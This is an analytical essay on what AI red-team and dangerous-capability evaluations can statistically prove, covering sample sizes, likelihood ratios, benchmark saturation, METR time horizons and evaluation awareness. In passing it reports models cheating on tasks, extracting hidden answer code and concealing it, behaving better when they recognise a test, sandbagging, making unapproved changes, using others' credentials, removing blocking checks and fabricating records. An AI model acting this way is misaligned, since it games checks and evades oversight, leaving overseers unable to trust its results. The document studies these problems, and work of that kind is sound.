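If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits the rule to a 1983 paper in a medical journal and applies it to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answer to any of them, the upper bound on its rate of harmful answers is about 0.57%, or one in 174. With 2,100 prompts, the bound would be 0.14%.

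The bound means that a model with a true rate above 0.57% would have passed the test less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.57%, which would also depend on what we believed before the test. A rate just below the bound could still matter a great deal, because the model could give more than 5,000 harmful answers to a million similar requests.

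The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent trials. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, so a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. If the prompts come in groups of 25 and the answers within a group are only slightly correlated (0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1), Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153. The upper bound then rises to roughly 2%.

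Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, for example, omits one such detail. For four of 328 prompts, testers judged at least one response more harmful than a standard refusal. They sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card does not give the number of harmful responses. A reader can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can produce a harmful response, between 0.33% and 3.09%, but not how often a user would receive one.

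The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But most of those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show whether the test prompts resemble real attacks.

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers models that misbehave only when a certain trigger is present. If the expected number of test queries containing the trigger is small, no method that only observes the model's answers can reliably estimate its risk in use. For instance, if one test query in 10,000 contains the trigger, a test of 5,000 queries has a 61% chance of never including it, even though users might supply it every day.

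### How far a clean result should change our minds

An upper bound doesn't tell us how much safer to consider a model after a clean test. For that we need to compare how well two hypotheses predict the clean result. In the likelihood ratio

[(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]^*n*,

If a model produces no harmful result in *n* independent trials, we multiply the odds that it is dangerous by [(1 − *q*₁)/(1 − *q*₀)]ⁿ. Here *q*₁ is the chance that one trial produces a harmful result if the model is dangerous, and *q*₀ is the chance if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to 0 makes danger much less likely.

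The table applies the formula to Kaur's illustrative rates. In each case, we initially assume that the model is equally likely to be dangerous or acceptable.

| Test with no harmful result | *q*₁ | *q*₀ | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 520 fixed prompts | 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 520 fixed prompts | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 49% |
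| 1 expert campaign | 90% | 10% | 0.11 | 10% |
| 1 expert campaign | 90% | 85% | 0.67 | 40% |

The same 520 prompts provide good evidence about fairly common harmful answers but almost none about the rare, catastrophic ones that people most want to rule out. A pass hardly distinguishes a model that gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 prompts from one that does so half as often, because both will usually pass.

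The last two rows concern campaigns in which an expert adapts the attack to the model's answers. Both succeed nine times in ten against a dangerous model, but one succeeds almost as often against an acceptable model, so its failure is weak evidence of safety. Companies that publish only an attack success rate therefore leave out half of what a reader needs. Kaur also warns that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each building on the last answer, has run one trial, not 100.

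Kaur calls it false certification when a model with a given harm rate passes without a single harmful answer. The probability depends on the size of the test:

| True harm rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
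| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A tester needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of false certification below 5% if the harm rate is 1 in 100, and nearly 300,000 if it is 1 in 100,000. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts. Kaur argues that when a harm is too rare to detect reliably with any feasible set of prompts, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of enlarging the set.

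Kaur's analysis is also a reason not to dismiss clean results altogether. A clean run of 520 prompts is strong evidence for a harm rate of 0.5% over one of 1%. Even a run with one harmful answer would favour the lower rate, because we would expect about five at the higher one. But if the choice is between 0.01% and 0.005%, a clean run of the same number of prompts barely changes the odds, while one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds of the higher rate.

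*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* is a preprint, and Kaur calls its mathematics elementary and claims no novelty for it. The harm rates are assumptions based on sparse published estimates. Kaur does not claim to know the rate for biological, chemical or any other catastrophic misuse, and nobody can yet say which row of the table applies to the novice's virus. The eight test sets also measure different things, and one checks whether models refuse harmless requests.

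In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat ruling out a capability as a formal test. The tester picks a safety threshold and asks whether the results justify concluding that the model's true success rate is below it. The test assumes the capability is present at that rate or higher unless the data show otherwise, so the burden of proof is on whoever claims it is absent. With a threshold of 1% and the usual 5% chance of error, the tester needs 299 trials without a success, or 473 if the model succeeds once.

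Ruling out several capabilities requires more trials for each one. If a developer excludes ten capabilities with a 5% chance of error for each, the chance that at least one exclusion is wrong can reach about 40%. The simplest correction that Bukkapatnam and Karuturi discuss divides the 5% among the ten capabilities, which raises the requirement from 299 clean trials for each to 528. They also describe a way to check the results as they come in, which can save up to 40% of the trials on average when the capability is absent.

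Applying these methods to published data showed that several widely cited evaluations had too few trials to support their negative findings at the thresholds their policy claims implied. The models may still have lacked the capabilities. More trials would fix only the statistical fault, because a thousand failures with poor scaffolding are weak evidence of what a model could do with good scaffolding.

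### Positive controls

The likelihood ratio lets testers check elicitation instead of taking it on trust. They can estimate *q*₁, the chance that the test would catch a dangerous model, by running the same test on a model they already know has the capability (a positive control). If the test often misses the capability in the control, it could easily miss it in the new model.

Suppose testers run ten separate campaigns against the control and succeed in six, which suggests that *q*₁ is about 60%. They then run three campaigns against the new model and fail each time. If campaigns can never succeed against a model without the capability, the likelihood ratio is 0.4³, or 0.064, and the chance of danger falls from 50% to 6%. Now suppose that nobody ran the control and that each campaign had only a 10% chance of catching a capable model. The same published result of three failures would then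 lower the chance of danger from 50% to only 42%.

Kaur says laboratories routinely build reference models of this kind but almost never publish how often their tests catch these models. Without that rate, readers cannot judge how strongly a null result suggests that a capability is absent.

AISI's Zero Energy simulation shows how a control can help. Until a model finished it, observers could not tell whether failures came from the models or from a flaw in the simulation. GPT-6 Astra's 11 complete runs showed that a model could finish it, which makes GPT-5.6 Sol's earlier failure more informative. Astra is still an imperfect control for Sol, because the software around the models might have suited Astra better.

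Positive controls have limits. Ten campaigns are too few to measure *q*₁ well, because six successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A control trained to show a capability may show it more readily than a model that acquired it by chance, and a new model that recognises the test might behave differently from the control. Testers also need to know how often their procedure flags an acceptable model, which Kaur considers harder to estimate. For a capability that no model is known to have, there may be no control, although people with the relevant skills could at least show that the tasks are possible.

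### Harm rates and capabilities

A low rate of harmful answers does not show that a model lacks a dangerous capability. A model may be able to explain exactly how to make a pathogen but refuse 999 times in 1,000, and a persistent user may still get the answer.

A low harm rate can be weak protection against such a user. If a model's harm rate is exactly at the upper bound that the rule of three gives after 520 clean prompts, an attacker who makes 520 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The attacker still has to recognise the correct answer. A hacker can do this by running the code, but a novice in biology might not be able to tell good advice from bad.

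Harm rates are the right measure for accidents, which become more frequent as more people use a system. Khurdi's agents, for example, carried out routine office tasks, and nobody was trying to make them do damage. Across nine models and 2,128 runs, no combination of model and task caused damage every time. Claude Opus 4.6 made an unapproved change in 5 of 32 runs of one task, so a tester who ran it once would have had an 84% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The tester would need 18 runs to bring that chance below 5%. Over the 13 combinations that caused damage in Khurdi's development data, a single run missed the damage 80% of the time. In a later set of five, it missed the damage 58% of the time, though Khurdi considers five too few to confirm the finding.

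For the novice's virus, capability matters more, because he can keep trying and may be able to remove the model's safeguards. Kaur explains that a clean result on a fixed set of prompts is poor evidence that the capability is absent. If very few prompts bring the capability out, a model that has it is nearly as likely to produce a clean result as a model that lacks it, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1. A single harmful answer that testers can reproduce would be close to proof that the model has the capability. To rule it out, they would need a procedure that reliably brings the capability out when it is present, and a positive control to confirm that the procedure works.

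A company can have strong evidence that its product seldom gives harmful answers but almost no evidence that the underlying model is incapable of giving them. Evidence about the product's answers supports a claim about its safeguards, but an argument that the model lacks the capability requires evidence about the model itself.

### What developers' reports state

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, compared the claims OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had made about their models with their published test results. His main complaint, in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, was that the companies did not explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety.

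OpenAI published four biology tests of its o3 model, which came close to the highest useful score on one and matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but gave no reason for placing them below that line. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" get users past the main bottlenecks, and supported this with six multiple-choice tests but no human scores for comparison. Anthropic noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which might have dangerous capabilities, but as Stein-Perlman points out, a weaker model can still be dangerous.

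Anthropic had also written, when discussing an earlier model, that LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests, had become too easy to be a valid "rule-out evaluation". In its Claude 4 report, Anthropic used the tests again and stated that the models were below the threshold, without mentioning its earlier judgement.

Some of the reasoning about cyber capabilities was better. DeepMind's models scored low enough on cyber tests to suggest that they lacked the dangerous capability, although the company did not state its thresholds. Anthropic argued that models that could not solve certain hacking puzzles were unlikely to help experts with real attacks. This argument has the right form because it identifies an easy task that any dangerous model should be able to do.

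Stein-Perlman also found signs of weak elicitation. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it, though it had scored 0.51 when METR did. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a similar test, and later about 0.72 after allowing the model several attempts. Stein-Perlman believes that the model in Meta's hacking test lacked dangerous cyber capabilities, but that Meta's tests had not shown this.

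Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, made a more systematic comparison. They took the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of that spring, and checked their chemical and biological tests against STREAM, a reporting standard that all three had helped to develop. At least one report met 16 of the 23 criteria in part or in full. No report met the other seven, which included two that an inability argument depends on:

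- a full account of how the testers elicited the model's best performance
- specific results that would prove the company's conclusion wrong

Examples from Reed and colleagues show how much such omissions can hide. On a test of virology troubleshooting, OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. Testers had asked the models to choose one correct answer to each question. When the test's makers asked for every correct answer, which is harder, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had hidden an improvement. Reed and colleagues also added expert scores to Gemini 2.5 Pro's results. The model outscored the experts on three tests and was roughly level with them on the other three, though on one of these the experts took a harder version.

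Developers report even less statistical information. In a preliminary review of nine documents that AI developers published between 2023 and 2025, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. None of the documents stated how strongly the trials depended on one another. According to *Audit Cards* (2025), most evaluation reports omit what kind of access the testers had to the model, so a reader cannot tell whether the testers had any advantage over an attacker.

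These criticisms mostly concern reports from 2025 and earlier, and some companies have since stopped claiming that they can rule out biological risks. But a more recent post on Redwood Research's blog similarly argues that tests of whether models behave as intended are less reliable than companies' reports suggest.

Stein-Perlman allows that some of the companies' practices may be justified for reasons they have not published. The gaps in the reports would be a minor fault under a rule-in standard, since the companies would not have to prove anything, but under a rule-out standard, a company that keeps its reasons to itself has not met its burden, even if they are good. Stein-Perlman thinks it should be easy for companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, while better elicitation and outside accountability would take more effort. If a company states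 which score would be decisive before it runs the test, outsiders can at least see whether it later changes that threshold.

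## How evaluations fall behind

Models have improved faster than evaluators can write harder tests, run longer studies or disguise tests as ordinary use, and fuller reporting would not keep a developer's tests up to date. Each of these three lags makes it harder to tell whether a threat model applies.

### Tests that nearly every new model passes

A test is most informative when some models pass it and others fail. Once every new model scores close to the maximum, the scores no longer show how much two models differ, or how far either exceeds what the test can measure. Evaluators call such a test saturated. The quick biology tests that Anthropic's models now mostly pass are nearly saturated, and newer tests have become saturated within months.

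*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes a suite of tasks for measuring how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Evaluators care about this because they read the written reasoning for signs that a model is hiding something. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers had forecast that by 2028 models could manage tasks that take a person seven minutes, and by the end of the decade tasks that take 30 minutes. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored so close to the maximum that they could only place it between eight minutes and an hour, a range entirely above their forecast for 2028.

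Harder tests take time to build, and models may soon solve them. AISI spent five months on its Zero Energy simulation, and an OpenAI model solved it in about five hours. AISI would need another simulation to find out how much more such a model can do.

### Too few long tasks

METR tries to avoid a fixed maximum score by measuring capability in units of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it, and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed half the time. To estimate the horizon, METR gives the model six attempts at each task, fits a curve relating its success rate to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

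To locate that point, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes. If the model completes nearly all of them, the estimate depends mostly on the shape METR assumed for the curve. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, out of a total of 228. It had measured human times for only five of the 31 and used estimates for the rest. A little over three months later, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

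In June METR (2026) could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol at all. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon depends heavily on how METR counts such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
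|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If horizons double every four months, that gap is about a year and a half of progress. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

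METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model had not reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That may well be right, but METR reached this conclusion without a reliable result from its own main test. For some threat models, the usual method of scoring exploits as failures also understates the dangerous ability. An agent that finds a hole in its test has already shown part of the ability it would need to evade its controls.

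Longer tasks would not necessarily make the tests more realistic. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks overstate what AI can do in practice, because their designers favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) partly supports this. In October, the company estimated that its agents completed on their own 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. By that measure, their 50% horizon is at most a few hours, far below METR's benchmark figures for recent models. But the estimates were 23% and 13% in March, so practical ability is also rising quickly. Outdated tests can therefore either overstate or understate what AI can do, and correcting for one error may make the other worse.

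### Studies that finish after the next model

METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model, and studies with human participants can take many months. If horizons double every *d* days, and a study's results appear *t* days after its models were the best available, those models have

2^(−*t*/*d*)

of the current horizon. With a doubling time of four months, a study that takes eight months spans two doublings, so it describes models with a quarter of the current horizon. METR's estimate of the doubling time depends on the starting year. It is 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The table gives the horizon of the models in a study as a share of the best horizon when the results appear.

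| Time until results | Doubling in 196 days | Doubling in 131 days | Doubling in 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 95% | 93% | 90% |
| 2 months | 81% | 72% | 62% |
| 8 months | 42% | 28% | 15% |
| 12 months | 28% | 14% | 6% |

A horizon does not measure biological or cyber danger. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude. No software task can show whether a novice can keep cells alive. The horizon also averages over many skills, so even with cybersecurity tasks included, it does not show whether a model could attack a defended network.

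A model with a quarter of another model's time horizon does not necessarily have a quarter of its ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks with results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long were almost equally hard for AI. Getting from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The table shows how quickly a study goes out of date, but it doesn't measure how much more dangerous the newer models are.

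Hong and colleagues' trial with novices, which used models from mid-2025, illustrates the delay. By February 2026, Anthropic was complaining that more powerful models are available by the time wet-lab studies finish.

Companies may also have stronger models than any outsider can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* covers an 11-week investigation in which METR learned that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026 and was already using them in its research. Since October 2025, its models' benchmark scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. If progress continues to speed up, a study of the same length will be more out of date by the time it ends.

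A study published late still has some value. If older models gave novices real uplift, stronger successors probably do too, so a positive finding remains good evidence. A null result goes out of date much sooner because it is weak evidence about a more capable model. But even a positive finding may arrive long after the company has released the model studied.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a timely test with enough hard tasks can mislead if the model recognises that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. In dangerous-capability evaluations, the main worry is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms and testers record a null result.

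OpenAI reported in a December post that each generation of its models detects tests better than the last, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models detect synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A new generation can therefore recognise a test environment that the previous one mistook for real use. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

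The effect of this awareness on a test result is hard to predict. Infobae describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real sessions with Codex, the company's coding tool. The models' written reasoning referred to being in a test in 57% to 84% of test runs, compared with 5% to 24% of real sessions. All six respected the warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, although awareness of being tested might be expected to improve their behavior.

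The models' beliefs about the purpose of the test may explain this result. When they correctly guessed that it tested whether they respected warnings, they succeeded 61% of the time. The rate fell to 23% when they thought it tested whether they resisted malicious instructions, perhaps because they mistook the warning for one. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real sessions only roughly and that six models are a small sample. But their result is a good reason not to assume that models always behave worse in real use than in tests.

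A smaller experiment found the effect that people usually fear, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two of Anthropic's models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the extra line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% and 53%). An evaluator who saw only the lower figure would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five. The post calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days, and this comparison uses a single test environment.

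Anthropic looks for evaluation awareness inside its models as well as in what they write. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, the company's investigators judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Readers therefore know that awareness affected many of the results, but not whether those results make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

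None of these findings shows that a model has hidden a dangerous capability. They mostly concern how models behave rather than what they can do. Testers have also had some success in checking for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) concluded, partly from an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning, that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. This check is reliable only to the extent that the written reasoning reflects why the model acted as it did.

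When METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's cheating and concealment were fairly obvious. METR found this reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch anything worse. If future models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because they may have learned to avoid detection. A developer could then no longer rely on a clean record to show that its model was safe, and would need evidence from inside its own systems that ordinary pre-release tests cannot provide.

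### The chance of noticing a crossed threshold

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models mathematically how weak tests delay a warning. It places danger on a single scale, which runs from 0 to 10 in its examples. A developer sets a threshold *T* on this scale, and the AI system has an unknown true level *L*. Testers estimate *L* as the highest level that any test reveals.

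A test for a level below the threshold cannot show that the system has crossed it. A test for a level above the system's true level will always come back negative. Only tests between *T* and *L* can therefore reveal the crossing. Bova and colleagues call the rate at which tests detect danger at each level their sensitivity. If the sensitivity between *T* and *L* is a constant *r*, the chance of detection is

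1 − e^(−*r*(*L* − *T*)).

We can derive this by dividing the distance between *T* and *L* into many small slices. The tests for each slice miss the danger with a probability slightly below 1, and multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that every test misses it, e^(−*r*(*L* − *T*)). If the sensitivity varies, the area under its curve from *T* to *L* replaces *r*(*L* − *T*).

Suppose the threshold is 7 and the system's true level is 8. Tests with a sensitivity of 0.5 have a 39% chance of detecting the crossing, while a sensitivity of 0.1 gives only about 10%. Detection becomes more likely as the system moves further past the threshold:

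| Sensitivity above the threshold | True level 8 | True level 9 | True level 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 63% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 18% | 26% |

With the weakest tests, even a system at the top of the scale would probably escape notice. On the same numbers, a null result is weak evidence that a system is below the threshold. Suppose we think a system is equally likely to be at level 8 or below the threshold, and the tests never raise a false alarm. A null result lowers the chance that it is at level 8 from 50% to 38% if the sensitivity is 0.5, but only to 48% if it is 0.1.

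Bova and colleagues also simulate testers who have good tests for lower levels of danger but poor ones above level 6. With the threshold at level 5, the testers fail to detect that it has been crossed about 10% of the time if their lower-level tests are very sensitive, and about 40% of the time if they are less sensitive. With the threshold above level 6, they miss the crossing more than 80% of the time in both cases. Better lower-level tests no longer help, because they don't cover the level where the threshold lies. Biology testers may be in a similar position, since their cheapest and best-developed tests measure knowledge that current models already have.

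In the model, this can happen without anyone noticing. Early investment produces tests that track danger well for a while. Competition then leaves companies less time and money for new tests, and the old ones become inadequate as AI systems grow more capable. The estimates of danger become badly wrong just after a period of accuracy, when people trust them most.

The numbers are illustrative, and the model makes considerable simplifications, such as putting all danger on one scale and allowing no false alarms. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, and found it hard to infer how sensitive those evaluations were. The model therefore helps explain why a warning might come late, but it cannot be used to calculate the chance that testers have missed a dangerous capability in a real system.

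### The zone of ambiguity

Evaluation lag weakens the evidence for both sides of the dispute about the burden of proof. Once models pass easy biology tests, a developer can no longer cite those tests as evidence that its model would be little help to a novice. But a pass does not show that a novice would succeed with the model's help. A trial with novices could provide better evidence, but it takes months and its results apply to older models.

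In February 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in which some of its models had clearly approached one of its capability thresholds, but the company could not tell whether they had passed it. Anthropic had expected the thresholds to be much less ambiguous, and now believes the science of evaluation is too immature to settle such cases.

Anthropic responded by adding safeguards as a precaution, so in these cases it followed something close to a rule-out standard. It had also hoped to use a crossed threshold to persuade other companies and governments to act. But its uncertainty left it with a weak case, because evidence that justifies a company restricting its own product may not justify restrictions on everyone else. Anthropic gave this as one reason for revising its commitments that month.

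This diagnosis deserves some caution, because a company that finds its thresholds ambiguous gains more room to decide what they require. But the ambiguity is also real. Hong and colleagues' trial neither showed nor ruled out uplift, and more capable models have since replaced all the ones they tested.

### What more money and effort could fix

Some of the lag comes from limited resources. After METR added long tasks to its suite in January, its estimates became more precise. The upper end of its interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes open-ended tasks and tasks much longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue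 on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR has also said it sometimes skips new models because its capacity is limited, which more staff could presumably change.

Evaluators could also spend money to measure human times instead of estimating them. In January METR had no measured time for 26 of its long tasks. If each takes eight hours and three experts attempt all of them, the work comes to 624 hours, which is affordable. The same work for 26 month-long tasks, at about 160 hours per attempt, would take roughly 12,500 hours, or six years of full-time work. If horizons keep doubling every four months, the cost of measuring human times for the longest tasks that models can do will rise eightfold a year.

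A rich company or government could pay even that, but measuring how long an expert needs for a four-month task would still take four months, and the horizon may have doubled again by then. Testers can rely on estimates instead, as METR mostly does for its longest tasks, but then they have less reason to trust the result.

AI might help testers keep up, but so far it seems to have helped developers more. METR attributes most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. This could change quickly if models get better at open-ended work, and testers would then have to decide how much to trust tests that models designed.

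Access is a separate obstacle. Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help its competitors. If a company chose to release more, or a law required it to, outsiders could check METR's reasoning. That might not settle the question, because METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remained uncertain.

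In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart make the strongest case that the lag is inherent, arguing that some limits would remain however thoroughly evaluators tested. Developers could tolerate slow tests if weaker signs of a dangerous capability always appeared well in advance. But the time between the first signs and the capability may be shorter than the interval between tests, or one improvement in training may produce both at once. Fine-tuning might stop a model from hiding an ability that people can demonstrate to it, such as exploiting a known type of software flaw, but it can't do this for an attack that no human has discovered, because nobody can write the training examples.

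Barnett and Thiergart limit this claim to the current paradigm, in which testers judge a model by its behaviour. Methods that examine a model's internals could eventually change this. Anthropic already uses them to look for evaluation awareness, but it has not yet shown how much that awareness distorts its results. So far, the evidence supports Barnett and Thiergart more strongly on awareness than on the measurement of long tasks. METR's intervals narrowed when it did more work, whereas OpenAI reports that its models still get better at spotting tests with each generation.

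RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) quotes OpenAI as wanting to know how models behave in "far more situations than we can ever test". Besides running fixed tests and monitoring models in use, the company gives AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Infobae reports that these agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. A larger search would probably find more such cases and so help to prove that a danger is real. It would be much less useful for proving that there is no danger, because what the agents find depends on their access and resources.

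## Setting the default by the cost of each error

A decision-maker with inconclusive evidence can make two errors. Releasing a dangerous system is a false negative, because it treats a real danger as absent. Restricting a safe system is a false positive. In the novice's case, a false negative could end in an epidemic, while a false positive would deprive students and researchers of a useful biology assistant and cost the developer sales. A rule-in standard mainly guards against false positives and a rule-out standard against false negatives, so choosing between them requires judging how bad each error would be.

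### Inductive risk

Philosophers of science call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner (1953) argued that scientists must make ethical judgements to handle this risk. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more confidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that their bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

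One objection is that scientists can report a probability and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner replied that anyone who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the figure is right, which takes the same kind of judgement. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks critics were right to fault his argument, but she defends its conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Rudner's reply seems too quick, because a tester can report a range and explain where it came from. But even with a range, under a framework such as OpenAI's, somebody eventually has to decide whether a model has reached the "High" level.

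In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), Heather Douglas finds similar judgements much earlier in the scientific process, where policymakers never see them. She discusses a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and looked for tumours. Pathologists classified the same slides of female rats' livers on three occasions and got different results. In the last review, which the paper industry requested in 1990, seven experts could not agree and settled the classifications by majority vote. That review led Maine to relax its rules. Treating every borderline growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer than it is and can lead to weak regulation, while treating them all as cancerous makes it look more dangerous than it is and may burden industry for nothing.

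AI evaluators make comparable choices when they score a test. METR's time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, differed widely depending on how it counted the model's attempts to cheat. Anyone who saw only one of these figures would not know that it depended on a scoring choice.

With a given test, researchers can reduce false positives only by accepting more false negatives, and vice versa. To reduce both, they need a better or larger test. Douglas reports that a two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost about $3 million. With 50 rats at each dose, such a study could not detect a chemical that caused cancer in one extra rat per hundred.

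Hong and colleagues' trial with novices had the same weakness, with a 64% chance of missing a doubling of the odds of success. Statistical convention allows only a 5% chance of a false alarm. Anyone who treats the null result as grounds for release accepts this imbalance, even though nobody planned it.

### The evidence threshold

The costs of the two errors can be turned into a standard of proof. Let *L*, the loss ratio, be the cost of releasing a dangerous model divided by the cost of restricting a safe one. If *p* is the probability of danger after a test, release has the lower expected cost when

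*p* × *L* ≤ 1 − *p*, or *p*/(1 − *p*) ≤ 1/*L*.

The left side of the second expression is the odds of danger after the test. These equal the prior odds, *O*, multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. Kaur derives from this that a null result permits release only if

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/(*L* × *O*).

The next table uses an invented loss ratio of 1,000 and gives the number of clean results that would meet the threshold in two kinds of test, prompts and expert campaigns. The prompts have to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5%. The expert campaigns succeed 60% of the time against a dangerous model and never against a safe one. All trials are independent.

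| Prior odds of danger | Highest likelihood ratio that permits release | Clean prompts needed | Failed campaigns needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:9,999 | 10 | None | None |
| 1:99 | 0.1 | About 460 | 3 |
| 1:4 | 0.004 | About 1,100 | 7 |

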